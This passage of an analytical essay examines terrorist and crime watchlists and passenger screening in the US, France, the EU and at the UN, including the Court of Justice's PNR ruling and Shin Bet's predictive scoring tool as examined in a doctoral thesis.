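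The board put the list at about 1.1 million people in August 2024. Fewer than 6,000 of them, or roughly half of one per cent, were US persons, though most of the reviews and recommendations concern this group. The list's size makes it difficult to maintain, but is not proof of error, since it covers suspects from all over the world. Reviewing every record once a year would mean checking about 3,000 a day, and the board confirmed that the government puts acquiring new information ahead of rechecking what it already has.

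Critics raise two complaints about accuracy, the first of which is that people are mistaken for someone on the list. According to the board, 40% of people initially flagged as a possible match turn out to be somebody else. Analysts catch these errors, but sometimes only after an officer has detained or searched the person. The other 60% do match an entry, but the figure doesn't measure whether that entry is justified.

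The second complaint is that many entries are not justified. The Justice Department's inspector general found errors in the list several times. About a third of the Americans on the list who sought redress in 2022 and 2023 came off it. That is a high rate, but some of them may have been rightly listed at first, and people who seek redress are not a random sample of those listed.

Bias is harder to assess. Nominators may consider race, religion or national origin as long as it is not the sole reason for a nomination, a safeguard described in Just Security as meaningless. The Council on American-Islamic Relations, a Muslim civil rights group, analysed leaked watchlist data and concluded that nearly all the names were Muslim. Names are an imperfect guide to religion, and the pattern could partly reflect the government's focus on groups such as al-Qaida. It could also reflect agents finding the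 same behaviour more suspicious in a Muslim. The board had access that outsiders lack and could have examined a sample of nominations to separate these explanations, but it did not look into the complaints.

### Beyond terrorism

The screening system now covers people whom nobody suspects of terrorism. In National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), signed in October 2017, President Trump directed agencies to share and use information about other "national security threat actors" much as they already did for terrorists. These included foreign spies, hackers, weapons proliferators and members of transnational criminal groups. Trump's second administration restarted the numbering, so a separate September 2025 memorandum on domestic terrorism and organised political violence is also called NSPM-7.

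The expansion began before the 2017 memorandum. In 2015 the Threat Screening Center started work on a programme to detect people involved in transnational organised crime, and it set up a separate watchlist for them. Some of that list also goes into the police database, so an officer at a traffic stop may see an alert from either watchlist. The centre's new name fits this wider role. The practical argument for sharing the system is strong, because a border officer needs the same kind of matching whether the suspect is a bomber or a trafficker. The disadvantage is that the public accepted the system as a response to mass murder, and each new category extends it to less exceptional threats.

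In early 2026 the journalist Ken Klippenstein made a more serious allegation, that DHS was keeping secret watchlists of Americans in connection with immigration enforcement. He reported that some had code names, including Sparta, Reaper and Grapevine. *ICE Expands Watchlist Effort* (Klippenstein, 2026) later described a contractor's job advertisement for an analyst to join a "watchlisting team" supporting Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people who are in the country illegally. The analyst would nominate people for a watchlist and "deconflict" earlier nominations. The reports followed an incident in Maine in which a federal agent told a protester filming him that there was a "nice little database" and that the protester was now considered a domestic terrorist.

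The department's spokesperson, Tricia McLaughlin, denied it, saying, "There is NO database of 'domestic terrorists' run by DHS." ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, told Congress that no database was tracking US citizens. Klippenstein's unnamed sources said these denials relied on a narrow definition of a database or a watchlist. They also said a senior official had privately acknowledged that the systems existed but insisted they were not watchlists.

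The advertisement is the only public document in this account, and it proves less than Klippenstein suggests. Federal agencies routinely nominate people to the central lists and need staff to sort out duplicate or conflicting nominations. The job was for a criminal analyst, so it may have concerned the existing organised-crime list, and Klippenstein himself acknowledged that it might involve only criminals and people in the country illegally. The claim about the code-named systems rests on anonymous sources, and outsiders cannot check it.

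McLaughlin's statement was also narrower than it appears. The FBI runs the terrorist watchlist, so DHS could truthfully say that it ran no such database even if its officers were passing on Americans' names. Lyons went further, and evidence of one file on a protester would contradict him. Under the published procedure, the agent in Maine could not have put the protester on the terrorist watchlist himself. Only the FBI can nominate someone for purely domestic terrorism, and the nomination would have to pass the reasonable-suspicion test. A private list inside a department would have no such check, so it matters whether one exists.

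### France's ranked list

The American subsets mainly determine what happens to a person at a checkpoint. France's FSPRT watchlist ranks people suspected of radicalisation to determine who monitors them. The government created it by decree in 2015, after the *Charlie Hebdo* attacks, and assigned it to UCLAT, a counter-terrorism coordination unit, according to the interior ministry's reply to a question in the National Assembly.

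A witness told an Assemblée nationale inquiry that officials built the first version of the watchlist by harmonising and combining data from several databases the intelligence services already used. The prefect, the state's representative in each département, then became responsible for keeping the local entries complete and up to date. A local evaluation group under the prefect, which usually includes the public prosecutor, checks that a service is actually following each person.

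The domestic intelligence service (DGSI) monitors people in the top tier, who may have their phones tapped and their location tracked. Local bodies handle the lowest tier, which includes people whom officials are still assessing. Anwar and Klonowska described a middle group of about 4,000 people in 2018. The territorial intelligence service watched this group, which officials did not consider an imminent threat. The DGSI can take over any file it wants, according to evidence given to the Assemblée nationale in its 2019–20 session, so its view of the danger is likely to prevail in a disputed case.

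The size of the top tier is uncertain. Anwar and Klonowska's figure of about 11,000 people for 2018 is hard to reconcile with the same parliamentary evidence, which put the DGSI's caseload at just under 3,200. The number may have fallen between the two counts, or the higher figure may include people followed by other services. The lower figure is probably the better guide to the DGSI's own workload. The witness said that the DGSI had known of every attacker since 2015 who was already known to any of the services. This is some evidence that serious cases reach the right agency, but it does not show that the DGSI had ranked those attackers highly, and other attackers were unknown to every service.

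The French figures have fallen in a way the American ones have not, but they mostly count active cases. The list contained more than 20,000 names at its peak in 2018. The interior minister counted 8,132 people in August 2020, according to a question in the Assemblée nationale, which heard in its 2023–24 session that the services were following a little over 5,000. When officials close a file, the data stay for another five years. Anwar and Klonowska reported that about 22,000 people remained on the list in 2020, so roughly 14,000 of them were no longer under active monitoring.

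An entry can also have effects outside the file. A French government decree allows another security database to record whether a person is in the FSPRT, so its users learn that someone has suspected the person but not why. The most disputed link is with Hopsyweb, a health database of people in psychiatric care without their consent. According to *Décret n° 2018-383*, a written question in the Assemblée nationale from an opponent of the measure, the government authorised Hopsyweb in May 2018 and a year later permitted officials to compare its names and dates of birth with those in the FSPRT.

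If the two records match, the prefect receives an alert and can ask the regional health agency for more information, according to the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. The stated aim was to prevent radicalisation. Several groups challenged the decree before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, arguing that it would cause a dangerous circulation of information about patients. According to the psychiatric magazine Santé mentale, the court rejected their claims and stressed that the comparison used only names and dates of birth. Even with only those inputs, a match discloses medical information, because the prefect learns that a particular suspect is in compulsory care.

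A further decree in April 2022 made the cross-checking automated and systematic. Three psychiatrists' associations objected, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. Officials no longer have to decide that a particular patient's name is worth checking, though the prefect still decides what to do about an alert. Anwar and Klonowska argue that such connections make it harder to see where a suspicion came from and for someone to get off a list.

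## How do screening rules pick out travellers nobody suspected?

A watchlist misses anyone no agency has nominated, so governments also search the bookings of all air passengers for patterns that resemble those of past offenders. The European Commission's web page on the EU's rules, *Passenger name record (PNR)*, presents this as a way to identify criminals and terrorists, especially those unknown to the police.

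Airlines collect passenger name records for commercial purposes. A record may include the full itinerary, a phone number, payment details, the seat and the baggage. *EU member states want to expand police surveillance of travel*, by the civil liberties group Statewatch, also lists in-flight meals. Passengers and travel agents supply much of this, and the police receive it unverified. Most items reveal little by themselves, but the Court of Justice of the European Union has pointed out that a whole record can show someone's travel habits, relationships, finances, diet or state of health.

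### From the booking to the border

In the EU, airlines send booking data to a Passenger Information Unit, an office that each member state must set up. Software there compares every booking with databases of wanted people and objects. It can also compare bookings with screening rules, which EU law calls "pre-determined criteria". Either comparison can produce a flag, called a "hit".

An officer at the unit then reviews the hit. If it still looks worth pursuing, it becomes a "match", and the unit passes it to the police or another authority with the power to act. That authority can stop the passenger, open an inquiry or do nothing. It may not base a decision that seriously affects the passenger on the software's result alone. If the officer disagrees with the software's result, the officer's view should prevail.

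A database hit and a rule hit call for different kinds of review. If the software has confused two people with the same name, the officer can compare their dates of birth. But when a rule flags a one-way ticket, the passenger usually did buy one, so the officer has to judge whether the pattern means anything in this case. The police may have no file on the passenger, so the booking could be most of the evidence.

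### One rule, worked through

Suppose investigators study 20 people who flew abroad to join an armed group. Most had a one-way ticket to the same city, booked within three days of departure and paid for by somebody else, and took only hand luggage. An analyst at the national unit writes a rule that flags any booking with all of these features.

Suppose also that 100,000 passengers fly to that city each year. Of these, 12,000 travel one way, and 2,000 of those booked within the last three days. Someone else paid for 400 of those 2,000, and 150 of those 400 checked no bags, so the rule flags 150 people. One of them may be on his way to the armed group. The others might include a student whose father paid for her to attend a funeral, a builder whose agency books his travel, and a woman leaving her husband with her sister's help. The rule would miss a recruit who bought a return ticket and never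 used the second half.

Changing three days to seven might double the number of people flagged. Under EU law the unit makes that choice. It sets the rules and regularly reviews them with the authorities that receive the matches. The law does not require a minister or a parliament to approve the three-day limit. The investigators also had some influence because they chose the 20 cases. If they looked only at recruits whom the police had caught, the rule describes how recruits who get caught travel.

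The law forbids criteria based on race, religion, political opinions, health and several other characteristics, so the analyst could not use a request for a halal meal as a criterion. Indirect discrimination is harder to avoid. If most people flying to that city belong to one ethnic group, most of those flagged probably will too, even though the rule doesn't mention ethnicity. The Court has held that even a neutrally worded rule must not put people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. If applied strictly, this requirement would exclude many rules based on a destination.

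The Court also wants rules to take account of exonerating circumstances. For example, the analyst might exempt passengers who had made the same trip in each of the last three summers. But the same judgment protects travellers' privacy by stopping the unit from keeping most passengers' records for more than six months, so the unit often won't have that history.

### What the Court of Justice allowed

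*Directive (EU) 2016/681* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2016), usually called the PNR Directive, sets the EU's common rules. It covers flights between the EU and other countries, and lets each member state add flights within the EU. Belgium put it into national law in December 2016. In July 2017, the Ligue des droits humains, a human rights association, asked the Belgian Constitutional Court to annul that law.

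In Belgium, associations can bring such a case without finding an individual affected by the law, as *A challenge to systematic and undifferentiated data collection through strategic litigation* explains. This is particularly useful here because a passenger flagged by a secret rule may never find out.

The Belgian judges referred ten questions to the Court of Justice, which ruled in June 2022 (Court of Justice of the European Union, press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19*, 2022). The Court found that the Directive set up surveillance that was "continuous, untargeted and systematic" and seriously interfered with privacy. It still upheld the Directive, on condition that states interpret their powers under it narrowly.

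| Issue | The Directive's wording | The Court's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes | Terrorist offences and listed serious crimes | Only those with an objective link, even an indirect one, to air travel |
| Flights within the EU | Each state may include some or all | All flights only during a genuine terrorist threat; otherwise selected routes or airports |
| Databases | "Relevant" databases | Only databases of people or objects sought or under alert |
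| Storage | Five years for everyone, with identifying details masked after six months | Six months for everyone; longer only if objective evidence links a passenger to a risk |
| Later police requests | Outside approval once six months have passed | Prior approval by a court or independent body from the start, except in urgent cases |

Without the limit on databases, a state could have read "relevant" to include its intelligence services' files, or even commercial databases, and used each booking as a search term. The Court objected that this would let officials build a detailed profile of people solely because they planned to fly. It also held that the Directive's list of purposes was complete. The Belgian law had included monitoring by the intelligence services, but the Court ruled that states could not use the data for unlisted purposes, which also excluded general border control and the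 fight against illegal immigration.

The required link to air travel is less restrictive than it might seem because it can be indirect. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, explains in its *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) that an indirect link exists when someone uses a flight to prepare an offence or to escape prosecution. Flying to a terrorist training camp would easily qualify. The board adds that the link must rest on facts and evidence, so a police officer's personal expectation would not be enough.

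Rules must also target people who "might be reasonably suspected" of terrorism or serious crime. This requirement is harder to meet, because the system is meant to find people nobody suspects. Fitting the rule can probably create the suspicion, but only if the rule is good enough to justify it. In the invented example, one recruit among 150 people would hardly make it reasonable to suspect the other 149. The officer reviewing a hit must drop it if nothing in it supports a reasonable suspicion. The data protection board goes further and says that the facts behind the targeting must be capable of supporting such a suspicion before screening begins.

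The Court relied heavily on human review because at least five in six of the people flagged in 2018 and 2019 turned out to be false hits. It told states to write clear rules for the reviewing officers and told units to keep records of their work, but it let the states decide most of what those rules say. *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula, Verfassungsblog, 2023) argues that this left the purpose and form of human review unclear.

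Passengers must also be able to understand how the rules work well enough to decide whether to go to court, though the authorities do not have to show them the rules at that stage. Thönnes and Vavoula inferred that the authorities would have to notify people of verified matches, although neither the Directive nor most national laws expressly required this when the two were writing.

### Why the Court excluded self-learning systems

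The Directive requires "pre-determined" criteria. The Court held that this word excludes self-learning systems "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process", including the criteria and the weight each one carries. A rule has not really been determined in advance if software can change it after officials have approved it.

The Court also worried about opacity. If nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, the reviewing officer has little to examine, a regulator would struggle to check whether the result was lawful, and the passenger would struggle to show in court that it was discriminatory. The Court had upheld the Directive because of the protection that review by officers, regulators and courts provides, so it could hardly accept a technology that might disable it.

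The argument from "pre-determined" clearly applies to a model that keeps adjusting itself as new bookings arrive, but not obviously to one that engineers train once on old bookings, test and then freeze. The argument from opacity would still count against a frozen model, which can be just as opaque. Verfassungsblog called the exact scope of the prohibition debatable, and that scope is probably the most important uncertainty.

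The Court treated opacity as a feature of artificial intelligence in general, which is too broad because some models can be explained. Software could also search old cases for patterns and propose a plainly worded rule for an analyst to accept or reject. That seems compatible with both arguments if the analyst examines the proposal properly. If she approves whatever the software suggests, the software has in effect written the rule, even though the rule is still fixed and readable.

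### How far states have complied

National governments first looked for a way to keep screening flights within the EU. The Czech presidency of the Council, where governments negotiate EU law, cited "strong operational reasons" for doing so in a note reported in Agence Europe's *Application of PNR Directive to intra-EU flights*. Several delegations saw serious disadvantages in covering only some flights, presumably in part because a suspect could choose a different route. The presidency therefore proposed exploring alternatives that might comply with the judgment.

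Members of the European Parliament suspected governments of trying to get around the ruling. In November 2022 the Commission assured them that states wanted to comply, according to Agence Europe's *Commission assures MEPs that Member States want to comply*. Statewatch also described the Council's discussions as an attempt to get around the ruling. This description goes further than the Council presidency's own words, which asked for lawful alternatives, but the later record gives the critics some support.

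By March 2025, nearly three years after the judgment, the European Data Protection Board knew of some states that had begun to adapt but still found "a substantial lack of implementation efforts" across the EU. Statewatch wrote that a data protection body had found most states had done nothing, which is stronger than the board's wording. The Council of the European Union's *Travel information* (2025), a September paper based partly on written comments from 17 delegations, reports that governments frequently complained of uneven implementation and that some blamed it for practical problems in using the data.

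Under the board's guidance, a small country with few airports may select nearly all its flights within the EU, provided that it assesses each one and limits how long the selection lasts. The board recommended repeating the assessment at least every six months. Officials therefore have to justify their choices, but a diligent government could still screen about as many flights as before.

Part of the judgment has since entered legislation. In December 2024 the EU adopted two regulations on advance passenger information, the passport and flight data that airlines collect at check-in. One includes criteria for selecting flights within the EU, which the board considered consistent with the ruling. Airlines will eventually send both this information and PNR data through a central EU router. The additional passport data should reduce name-matching mistakes, but it will not improve a poor screening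 rule.

Governments have been discussing whether to extend the system to other forms of transport. In the Council paper, the Danish presidency proposed starting with passenger data that ferry and cruise operators already collect, and possibly moving on to long-distance trains, buses and number-plate cameras. Several delegations wanted to make the existing system work first. The paper also raised possible uses for border management and migration, which would need a new legal basis because the Court has ruled that the Directive does not allow them.

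Statewatch gave two examples of travel data moving into welfare administration. A French legislative proposal would allow passenger name record (PNR) data to be used against benefit fraud. In Britain, officials used Home Office travel data to help decide payments to families, and almost half of the families first flagged as having emigrated were still living in the country. Those families lost or risked losing money because of records made for another purpose. The European Commission began an evaluation of the PNR Directive in September 2025 and was due to finish it in mid-2026.

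### The American systems

The United States built its version earlier. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) runs the Automated Targeting System, which began by screening cargo and now also screens travellers entering and leaving the country. It compares bookings and passport data with the terrorist watchlist and other law-enforcement records, and applies screening rules that officials draw from intelligence and past cases. Officers then review the results and may send a traveller for further inspection.

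The steps are therefore much the same as in Europe, but the legal limits differ. An agreement on the transfer of European passengers' data to the United States, which took effect in July 2012, allows American authorities to keep the records in an active database for five years and then in a dormant one for up to ten more. Someone who flies from Brussels to New York falls under both sets of rules, so an American database can still hold the booking long after the Belgian unit should have deleted it. No American court has imposed a comparable ban on self-learning systems.

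Quiet Skies, a programme run by the airport security agency TSA, extended this kind of screening to surveillance during flights. In a letter to the homeland security secretary, the House Oversight Committee (2025) said the programme used travel patterns and behavioural indicators to flag people who were not on government watchlists. Federal air marshals, armed officers who travel undercover on some flights, then watched those people. TSA ran its rules through CBP's targeting system, so it relied on another agency's data and software to choose whom its own officers would follow.

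The homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, ended the Quiet Skies programme on 5 June 2025. She said it cost about $200 million a year and had not stopped a single terrorist attack, according to the Washington Examiner. She also accused the Biden administration of using it against political opponents. Mark Green, the Republican chairman of the House Committee on Homeland Security, agreed, saying in the committee's *Chairman Green Applauds Secretary Noem’s Move to Dismantle Quiet Skies Program* (2025) that it had ended up working as a political watchlist. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, said in the committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Kristi Noem Continuing to Play Politics* (2025) that Noem was lying.

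The public statements do not settle this dispute. A politician flagged for an ordinary travel pattern may have been a false positive, with no political motive involved. Abuse would more likely involve someone writing a rule to catch a particular person, or adding and removing names by hand. Reviewers could distinguish these cases using a log of rule changes and exemptions. The claim about attacks is also weaker than it sounds, because attacks are so rare that even a useful programme might not have stopped any. Still, a programme that expensive should have some other evidence of benefit.

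Rule-based screening continued after Quiet Skies ended. CBP still has the targeting system, and *DHS ends costly TSA surveillance program*, an article from the conservative activist group TPUSA, quotes the department's announcement that TSA would continue "important vetting functions". The secretary could close the programme without asking Congress or a court, and another secretary could presumably start something similar with new rules.

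### ETIAS moves the screening to before the journey

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will apply screening rules to people who can visit Europe without a visa. British travellers, for instance, will have to fill in an online form and pay €20 for permission to enter 30 countries, as Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos* explained. Software will compare each application with security databases and risk indicators.

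Most applicants should receive permission automatically from the software. If it produces a hit, staff at a central unit will check it and send confirmed hits to one of the participating countries, where officials, not the software, decide whether to refuse the application.

Frontex, the EU's border agency, hosts the ETIAS central unit, which is responsible for identifying the risks, indicators and screening rules. These cover illegal immigration and epidemic disease as well as security. Under the PNR Directive, by contrast, each national unit decides which patterns to look for. Central control means that one poorly chosen ETIAS indicator could affect applicants to all 30 countries, but it also gives critics a single office to question.

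A fundamental rights board advises Frontex on the screening rules. According to Statewatch's *Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS*, the board listed nationality and city of residence among prohibited indicators because they can stand in for race or ethnic origin. The board gave the example of Detroit, where about 80% of residents are Black. An indicator based on the city could expose Black applicants to more suspicion even if the form had no question about race.

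The advice is hard to reconcile with the law that created ETIAS, which allows indicators to combine data that include nationality and city of residence. Perhaps the board means that these data cannot be used alone. If it means a complete ban, Frontex would have to give up some of the main information the law lets it use. The board's meaning should become clearer once the system is running, provided that somebody outside Frontex can inspect the indicators.

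ETIAS had no launch date as of mid-October 2026. The EU had planned to start it in the last quarter of the year and make it compulsory in early 2027, but Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported in August that it had been postponed indefinitely. *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* (Corry, 2026) linked the latest delay to the Entry/Exit System, the EU's new border register for visitors from outside the bloc. The application site had not opened, but Frontex and a travel agents' association had already found more than 150 fraudulent websites aimed at travellers.

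### How the United Nations spread the model

In December 2017, when governments feared that foreign fighters would return home from Syria and Iraq, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2396. It required every member state to develop the ability to collect, process and analyse passenger name record (PNR) data. States also had to create watchlists and collect biometric data. Van den Meerssche noted that the resolution emphasises risk assessments and screening procedures, and encourages cooperation with technology companies in gathering digital data.

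The resolution legally required governments to build the system, but many had neither the software nor a passenger unit. The UN's Countering Terrorist Travel Programme offers help with both. Its software, goTravel, grew out of a system the Netherlands donated. Using it spares poorer countries from designing a complicated system themselves or buying one from a private supplier on whatever terms they can get.

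A former UN special rapporteur, quoted by Statewatch, called the software "experimental" and said nobody had formally reviewed how accurately it identifies named people or profiles passengers by risk. The lack of a review does not mean the software works badly. Engineers could test the name matching once for all users, but the accuracy of risk profiling depends on the rules each government writes, so it would need a separate evaluation in each country.

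The resolution required states to respect human rights, but it contained nothing like the detailed limits that the Court of Justice later imposed, and the software does not include them either. A government with weak courts could write a rule that flagged everyone flying to a city where exiled opponents were holding a conference. The software would search for that pattern just as it would for one based on recruits to an armed group. The government could present this capability as part of its international obligations.

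The security agencies that receive the data probably gain the most from this arrangement, because they can see the travel plans of people they have never investigated and choose which patterns count as suspicious. The Security Council's members also gained influence, because they created a duty that other countries' parliaments had little opportunity to reject. The software's designers have less influence, but they decide, for instance, whether an analyst needs a colleague's approval to change a rule and whether the system records the change.

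The EU can counter this to some extent, because it allows transfers of PNR data to foreign authorities only on a legal basis that meets its standards. In 2017 the Court of Justice set conditions for an agreement with Canada, and the EU and Canada signed a new one in October 2024 that the European Commission says meets all of them. Norway and Iceland signed their own agreements a year later. The requirement gives governments that want data on flights from the EU a reason to accept European limits, but it offers little protection to passengers travelling between two countries outside the EU.

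## What happened when a security service let a model rank potential attackers?

In January 2016 Israel's domestic intelligence service, the Israeli Security Agency (Shin Bet), began scoring young Palestinians by how likely they seemed to carry out an attack. Its agents used the scores to decide whom to call, whom to report to the Palestinian Authority and whom to arrest. Security services seldom let outsiders study such systems, and most of what the public knows about this one comes from a doctoral thesis, *Do Algorithms Dream Up Electric Terrorists?* by Nery Ramati (2025).

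Ramati used to be a defence lawyer in the Israeli military courts, which try Palestinians from the occupied West Bank. In February 2016 a family asked him to represent their 19-year-old son, Sohaib, who had been under arrest for five days. When the police asked Sohaib whether he was planning an attack, he said no. He was charged with incitement over five Facebook posts praising dead attackers. He had forty Facebook friends, most of them apparently relatives, and no post had more than twenty likes. When Ramati argued that the case looked like a mistake, the judge leafed through the indictment and said it was "an artificial intelligence case", the latest of several that week. The prosecutor stared at the judge, who dropped the subject and refused bail.

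### How the evidence came out

Two retired agents gave anonymous interviews in April 2022. The thesis calls them DB, a senior analyst who worked on the tool from the start, and BC, a regional commander near Ramallah who helped assess its output. The two men were more willing to talk because the officers who led the project had already praised it in articles, press interviews and a book.

The statistics and indictments came from a freedom of information request. The army released monthly attack figures in April 2021 but withheld most of the indictments, saying that staff would have to read 6,000 files to find the right ones. In court, a technical officer's testimony showed that staff could search the files by keyword, and in November 2022 a Jerusalem judge ordered disclosure. The state appealed, arguing among other things that releasing the documents would violate Palestinians' privacy, but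 later withdrew the appeal. Ramati received 254 indictments in December 2023, almost three years after his request.

Ramati never saw the software and could not interview any of the judges. A former soldier who had helped to build the tool agreed to meet him in October 2023, but war broke out eight days before the appointment. Ramati had defended hundreds of Palestinians, writes openly that he supports their cause, and doubted from the beginning that such a model could work. To guard against bias, he first tested the agency's claims using its own definitions and figures. That is a sensible precaution, though he still had to make several judgement calls.

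### Building the model

The agency wanted the tool because of a wave of violence that began in October 2015. It recorded 218 attacks in September and 601 in October, and many of the new attackers were young people with knives who belonged to no organisation. The Algemeiner's *Israel's Latest Weapon Against Lone Terrorists* (2016) explained that an organised cell leaves traces such as phone calls, money transfers and purchases of chemicals, while someone acting alone may tell nobody. The agency's large network of informers was of little use when an attacker had told nobody about the plan.

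Sasi Elia, who ran the agency's technology division, said he had two months to build a system. Before the software scored anyone, his colleagues decided whom it would watch, and therefore who could become a suspect. According to DB, they chose men aged 16 to 25 who used social media, had no known affiliation and lived in areas of intense conflict, about 200,000 people in all. They left out Gaza, Palestinians with Israeli citizenship, and Israeli settlers, some of whom were attacking Palestinians in the same places at the same time.

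The agency and military intelligence then pooled their data, which included social media activity, calls and messages, phone locations, movements through checkpoints, camera images, and records of families and households. Under military law in the West Bank, the agency can obtain residents' phone and internet records without a judge's approval.

The developers trained the model on profiles of people who had already attacked or tried to. The agency counted 138 individual attacks by 149 people between October 2015 and January 2016. DB remembered adding some profiles of "non-individual attackers", presumably people who had acted for an organisation, to give the model a contrasting group. Ramati accepts that conditions were unusually good for predicting terrorism. The pool was fairly small, the cases were recent and numerous, and everyone came from the same population.

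The examples covered 67 stabbings, 54 shootings and 17 vehicle attacks, and a man who fires a rifle from a distance may have little in common with one who runs at soldiers with a knife. Most of the attackers had died, so the agency interviewed survivors to learn which of the signs in the data mattered. Only five of the 22 survivors had hurt anyone. The rest included a boy who walked up to a checkpoint, laid a knife on the ground and raised his hands. He told the police that he wanted to go to prison. A model trained on cases like his would partly learn to recognise unhappy teenagers who want to be arrested.

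### From a score to a phone call

The tool went into use in mid-January 2016. Elia told an interviewer that anyone above a certain score was "probably a lone attacker", but nobody has said publicly who chose that cutoff. He also described instructions going straight from the system to forces in the field, but DB, BC and Arik Barbing, who headed the agency's cyber unit, all said that an agent or analyst assessed the alerts first. Their account is more likely because three people with different jobs gave it.

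At first the tool produced dozens of alerts a day, most of them irrelevant. DB described it as "shooting all over the place". Agents rated the relevance of each alert, and the developers fed the ratings back into the model. The alerts improved, but it is not obvious that they became better at identifying future attackers, because agents could say whether a young man looked like a plausible attacker but hardly ever whether he would have attacked. The model was therefore learning to predict the agents' judgments, much as the FBI's tip score was trained on the choices of earlier reviewers.

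DB said the tool produced about twenty names whether the region was tense or calm. Ramati takes this as a sign that it was not adapting to events. But the developers may simply have built it to list the highest scorers each day. Such a list would always have names on it, so it would give agents an order of priority without showing whether anyone on it was dangerous.

Agents telephoned most of the people they had not ruled out after checking their names. The agent would tell the young man "we know what you are doing and we are watching you", and DB thought this warning was often sufficient. Agents also rang parents, because Barbing believed that families could restrain someone whom the agency could not. They could also give the name to the Palestinian Authority, whose officers would pick the man up and talk to him for a few days.

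Arrest was reserved for the cases that seemed most urgent. DB said it could not wait if someone who already fitted the profile had just posted a picture with a weapon or suddenly shaved off his beard. He estimated that the tool had led to about 2,000 identifications and that prosecutors charged roughly 5% of those people.

### What the indictments contained

No indictment mentions the tool, so Ramati had to work out which cases came from it. He excluded cases from before January 2016 and cases in which someone else had given evidence against the defendant before the arrest. That left 154 indictments that charged incitement and mentioned Facebook. Some of these came from a separate army project, in which Arabic-speaking soldiers browsed Facebook for popular accounts that encouraged violence.

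He told the two groups apart by the kind of person each project was looking for. The army wanted influential accounts, and one of its defendants had more than 26,000 followers. The agency wanted people who might be influenced. He therefore attributed a case to the tool if it showed no clear sign of the army's project and met at least two of three tests: the account was small, few people had reacted to the posts, and the posts were personal or showed weapons and the last one appeared shortly before the arrest. He attributed 104 indictments to the tool and 41 to the army, and nine were unclear.

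The total agrees well with DB's estimate, since 5% of 2,000 is 100. But DB was speaking from memory, and some cases could be wrongly sorted even if the total is correct. An ordinary tip about a boy with a small Facebook account would look the same on paper.

None of the 104 indictments contained supporting evidence of a planned attack, such as a farewell letter, a weapon, a friend or relative who knew of a plan, or a confession. The lack of confessions is the most striking, because the agency's interrogations in the territories usually produce one in about 97% of cases, and the police get one in about 63%. Ramati had found strong signs in earlier research that the agency's harsh methods led to false confessions, but these indictments did not contain even those.

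Part of the result follows from how he chose the cases. He had already removed those with earlier testimony from others, so the remaining files were bound to contain less of it. He also looked only at incitement charges, and prosecutors might have brought a more serious charge against a man who admitted to a plot. The army told him that no indictment from the period had planning or attempting an attack as its main charge, so he is less likely to have missed a group of confessed plotters. Some could still be among the people Israel held without trial, whose files he could not see.

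Israeli minister Gilad Erdan gave a very different account in 2018. Inquirer's *Israeli authorities foil Palestinian attacks through social media monitoring* reports that a similar system had caught over 200 people who, he said, confessed to planning attacks. The two accounts may not concern the same tool. Erdan was describing a team his ministry had set up with the agency and the justice ministry, and the team's suspects included Arab citizens of Israel, whom the agency's model did not cover. If even a few dozen of the confessions came from the agency's tool, they should appear in court records, and the government could settle the matter by releasing those records.

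The posts were ordinary for the time and place. Across 614 of them, the most common word was "martyr" in its various forms, with 305 uses. The Arabic word, *shahid*, has come to mean a suicide attacker in Hebrew, but Palestinians also use it for a bystander Israeli forces have killed. The New Arab's *Israel using computer algorithm to detain Palestinians* also lists it among the keywords the security forces searched for. Ramati suspects that the tool mostly scanned public Facebook posts for terms its makers had chosen, and that it may not have learned anything.

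He may be right, but the indictments are weak evidence for it, because a prosecutor who charges someone with incitement has to show the court what that person published and has no reason to reveal phone locations. Of the 104 defendants, 18 were in Israel without a permit when they were caught, compared with none of the army's 41. That could mean that the model gave weight to where a phone was, which would count against his view, or that the police picked them up for the missing permit and looked at Facebook afterwards.

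### Did attacks fall because of the tool?

The agency's leaders credit the tool with helping to end the wave, but that is hard to accept given the monthly figures. Recorded attacks fell from 601 in October 2015 to 317 in November and 237 in December, so more than half of the decline came before the tool was in use. Attacks kept falling, to 165 in January and 84 in May. The tool may have contributed to this later decline, but so may several other measures Israel was taking, including arrests of popular inciters, closer work with the Palestinian Authority and the withdrawal of work permits from attackers' families.

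Ramati compared the periods before and after activation with a t-test, a standard way to check whether two averages differ by more than chance would usually produce. The result was p = 0.16, which he suggested a counter-terrorism agency might see as an 84% chance that the tool was connected with the fall in attacks.

That is a common misreading of a p-value. A p-value is how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference between the periods. Here it was 16%. Because the calculation assumes there is no difference, it cannot also give the probability that there is none. Suppose someone tosses a coin from her pocket nine times and gets seven heads. The p-value is 0.18, but that does not make the coin 82% likely to be biased, because nearly all coins are fair and seven heads in nine tosses is not strange enough to outweigh that. Estimating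 the chance that the tool worked would similarly require knowing how plausible that was beforehand and what the figures would look like if it did.

The p-value of 0.16 is uncertain. The thesis does not specify which monthly figures went into the test, and a plain t-test on the totals in the thesis gives about 0.02, which many researchers would call significant. Even that result is weak evidence that the tool worked. The average for the earlier months includes the October peak, so the later average would have been lower even if the wave had ended on its own. The totals also include petrol bombs, which accounted for most attacks before the wave and which the tool was not designed to predict.

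The agency's other argument is the number of attackers it says it stopped. Its head, Nadav Argaman, told a conference that technological, intelligence and operational changes had stopped more than 2,000 potential lone attackers in a year, according to Fox News. Chorev's *The Wave of Lone Wolf Attacks in Israel* counts about 340 lone attacks in the whole year-long wave.

Stopping 2,000 people in a year means stopping about 167 a month. In the first three months of the wave, before the tool existed, the agency had recorded an average of 46 individual attacks a month. If everyone stopped had been about to attack, the number of potential attackers would have had to more than triple just as the violence was dying down. The figure much more likely includes many people who would never have attacked anyone. DB similarly explained that the total depends on what one counts. It could reach the thousands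 if it included everybody who ever received a warning call, but would be far smaller if it included only arrests.

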